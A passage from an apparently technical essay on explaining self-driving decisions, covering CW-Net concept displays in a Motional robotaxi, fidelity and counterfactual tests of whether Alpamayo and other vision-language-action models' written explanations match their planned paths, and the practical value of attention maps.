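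The researchers installed CW-Net in a car from the robotaxi company Motional, with a safety driver at the wheel. In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. An attention map might have highlighted that part of the road, but it couldn't have shown that the planner was reacting as if a vehicle were there.

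In another test, the car kept stopping for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist. The display indicated that it hadn't, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis found that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision and that a separate emergency system had stopped the car. CW-Net's explanations cover only the planner, so they could not identify the emergency system as the cause.

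According to MIT News, online studies using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas found that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. Correct predictions are stronger evidence that an explanation helps than ratings of usefulness are, because people can like an explanation that teaches them nothing about the car.

Tomov, a co-author who works at Motional, puts the difference in driving performance at less than 1%. He calls the explanations causally faithful because the last part of the planner acts only on the concepts. This is a better guarantee than attention offers, but it covers the planner with CW-Net inside, not the original planner whose decisions the researchers trained it to imitate. A concept's score may also respond to something other than what its name suggests. MIT News describes the classifier as accurate in a wide range of settings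 but gives no figures.

### Driving models that explain themselves in writing

Vision-language-action models take camera images, write a short explanation and output a path for the car. A typical explanation says that the car will move right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane. *Alpamayo-R1*, a 2025 report by the chipmaker NVIDIA on one of these models, calls the explanations a "Chain of Causation" and says that the training examples came from automatic labelling combined with human work.

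Mayumu and colleagues tested this model on 100 driving clips, three times per clip with different random seeds. They report an overall reasoning fidelity of 42.5%, the average of two scores from the 282 runs with usable data on nearby objects.

The first, entity fidelity, averaged 35.3%. It compares the things that the text mentions with labels for what was around the car:

$$F_{\text{entity}}=\frac{|E\cap E^{*}|}{|E\cup E^{*}_{\text{relevant}}|}$$

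Here *E* is the set of things the text mentions, *E*\* is the set of things present, and *E*\*relevant contains those present within certain distances. If the text mentions only the car ahead when there is also a car in the next lane and a pedestrian on the sidewalk, the score is 1/3, even if only the car ahead affected the plan. A text that listed everything nearby would score 1 without showing what the plan depended on.

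The same problem affects the 94 "missed pedestrians". These are runs in which the text didn't mention a pedestrian who was within 30 metres in front of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, so someone on the sidewalk behind the car would count. The figure doesn't show that the model failed to detect 94 people, or even that it should have mentioned them.

The second score, action fidelity, compares the action in the text with the planned path, and it averaged 49.6%. For example, if the text says the car will stop, the car's speed at the end of the path has to be below 0.5 metres per second. When the text said the car would stop, the planned path failed this test 37.9% of the time. A passenger who read that the car was stopping for a pedestrian could be dangerously wrong.

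Some of these mismatches may be harmless differences in timing. *VLADriveBench* (2026) also tested Alpamayo-R1 and found that when a pedestrian was crossing at close range, the model's text and planned action agreed in only 40% of cases. The car often braked early and was almost stationary while the text was still an instruction to slow down. Under the rules Mayumu and colleagues used, a car that has nearly stopped can't slow down enough to count as matching that instruction.

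Entity fidelity checks the text against the scene, and action fidelity checks it against the path. Neither score measures faithfulness, which is whether the text states what the path depended on. For example, if the car slows for a red light while a pedestrian waits nearby, "slowing for the pedestrian" would pass both checks because it mentions a real person and the correct action, but it would give the wrong reason.

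In a separate experiment, Mayumu and colleagues come closer to testing dependence by blurring the front camera's images and covering 10% of the picture. In 83.4% of 265 runs, both the text and the path changed, which they classify as faithful. In 14.3%, the path changed but the text didn't, which they call a silent failure. These labels are hard to accept because the text also varied between random seeds in 88 of the 100 original clips, so a change in the text after blurring may just be this ordinary variation. The experiment also doesn't show that the new text gives the right reason for the new path.

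### Changing the text and watching the path

A more direct test is to edit the explanation and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted the explanation, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed its meaning, for example from "stop" to "proceed". To allow for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They then expressed each change in the path as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

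For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an average effect of 15.65%, but changing its meaning had an effect of only 3.26%. These models seem to respond more to the presence of text in the usual form than to its meaning. The newest model, Alpamayo-1.5, responded more to meaning, with effects between about 14% and 19%. For Alpamayo-R1, having another language model rewrite the decision had an effect of about 15%, but the two other changes in meaning had effects of about 3% or less.

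Weak dependence on the text undermines the claim that the text is the reason for the path, but it is not a fault in the planner. If the cameras show a truck on the left, the planner should not steer left because someone put a false sentence in the text.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove the object named in a model's explanation. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the new planned path didn't always match the new explanation. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from moving right to moving left, while its planned path stayed about the same.

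Even when its text was not edited, Alpamayo-R1's path ended on the side named in the text in only 59 of 121 cases, about the rate expected by chance. Mayumu and colleagues reported 100% consistency for small sideways movements by the same model, but they don't give their criterion for those movements, so the two results are hard to reconcile. The lower figure may be too low, because a car that moves slightly left on a road curving right can still end up to the right of where it started. AutoVLA's path matched the side stated in its text in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset, although changing the meaning of the text had little effect on the path.

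A plausible attention map has the same problem. Alpamayo-R1 learned from written explanations of recorded driving, so it can produce the reason a person would give for a manoeuvre even if its own plan doesn't depend on that reason. Fluent text may even be more misleading than a map, because it gives the reader a cause, whereas someone looking at a bright patch has to infer one.

The text can still be a useful warning sign. Alpamayo-R1's paths had an average error of 2.28 metres when reasoning fidelity was below 50% and 1.69 metres when it was higher. A monitor could flag cases where the text and the path disagree without assuming that either explains the other.

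### The practical case for attention maps

Attention maps take almost no computation at run time if the model stores its attention weights, so one research vehicle can display them as it drives. They also work with existing models, whereas MulCPred and the Sparse Prototype Network require engineers to train a new predictor. CW-Net needed a very large set of labelled scenes.

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) argues that attention gives complementary insight because it influences the output indirectly. Tests that only compare inputs with outputs may miss the value of seeing a step inside the model. This argument is reasonable for engineers, who may want to find a fault in that step. When the robot controller's attention collected on empty parts of the image, researchers traced the odd maps to abnormal position signals that they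 could correct.

*VLG-Drive* (2026) shows how an attention map can lead to a test. In this driving planner, the strip of image features along the expected path made up 2.19% of the grid but received 12.89% of the attention, about six times its share. Attention also shifted with the route. The front-left camera got 36.9% and the front-right camera 23.6% when the command was to turn left, compared with 15.1% and 32.8% when it was to turn right. The researchers then replaced selected features with the average for the same camera and recalculated the path. They concluded that the planner depends on a small group of features along the road ahead. Producing the maps took extra computation, because the researchers had to repeat the attention calculations to recover the weights.

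Attention maps can also reduce the number of masking tests. Masking each of 196 image patches one at a time in 1,000 pedestrian clips takes 196,000 runs, while masking only the ten most attended patches takes 10,000. An engineer should also mask ten random patches in each clip, for a total of 20,000 runs, to check whether the attended patches affect the prediction more. If they don't, the maps are a poor way to choose which patches to test for that model.

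A strange attention map is a good reason to run a test, but the test is still worth running when the map looks ordinary. In driving scenes with two relevant objects, the usual way of reading PlanT's attention missed about half of those objects. Reading a crossing predictor's attention could miss a pedestrian in the same way.
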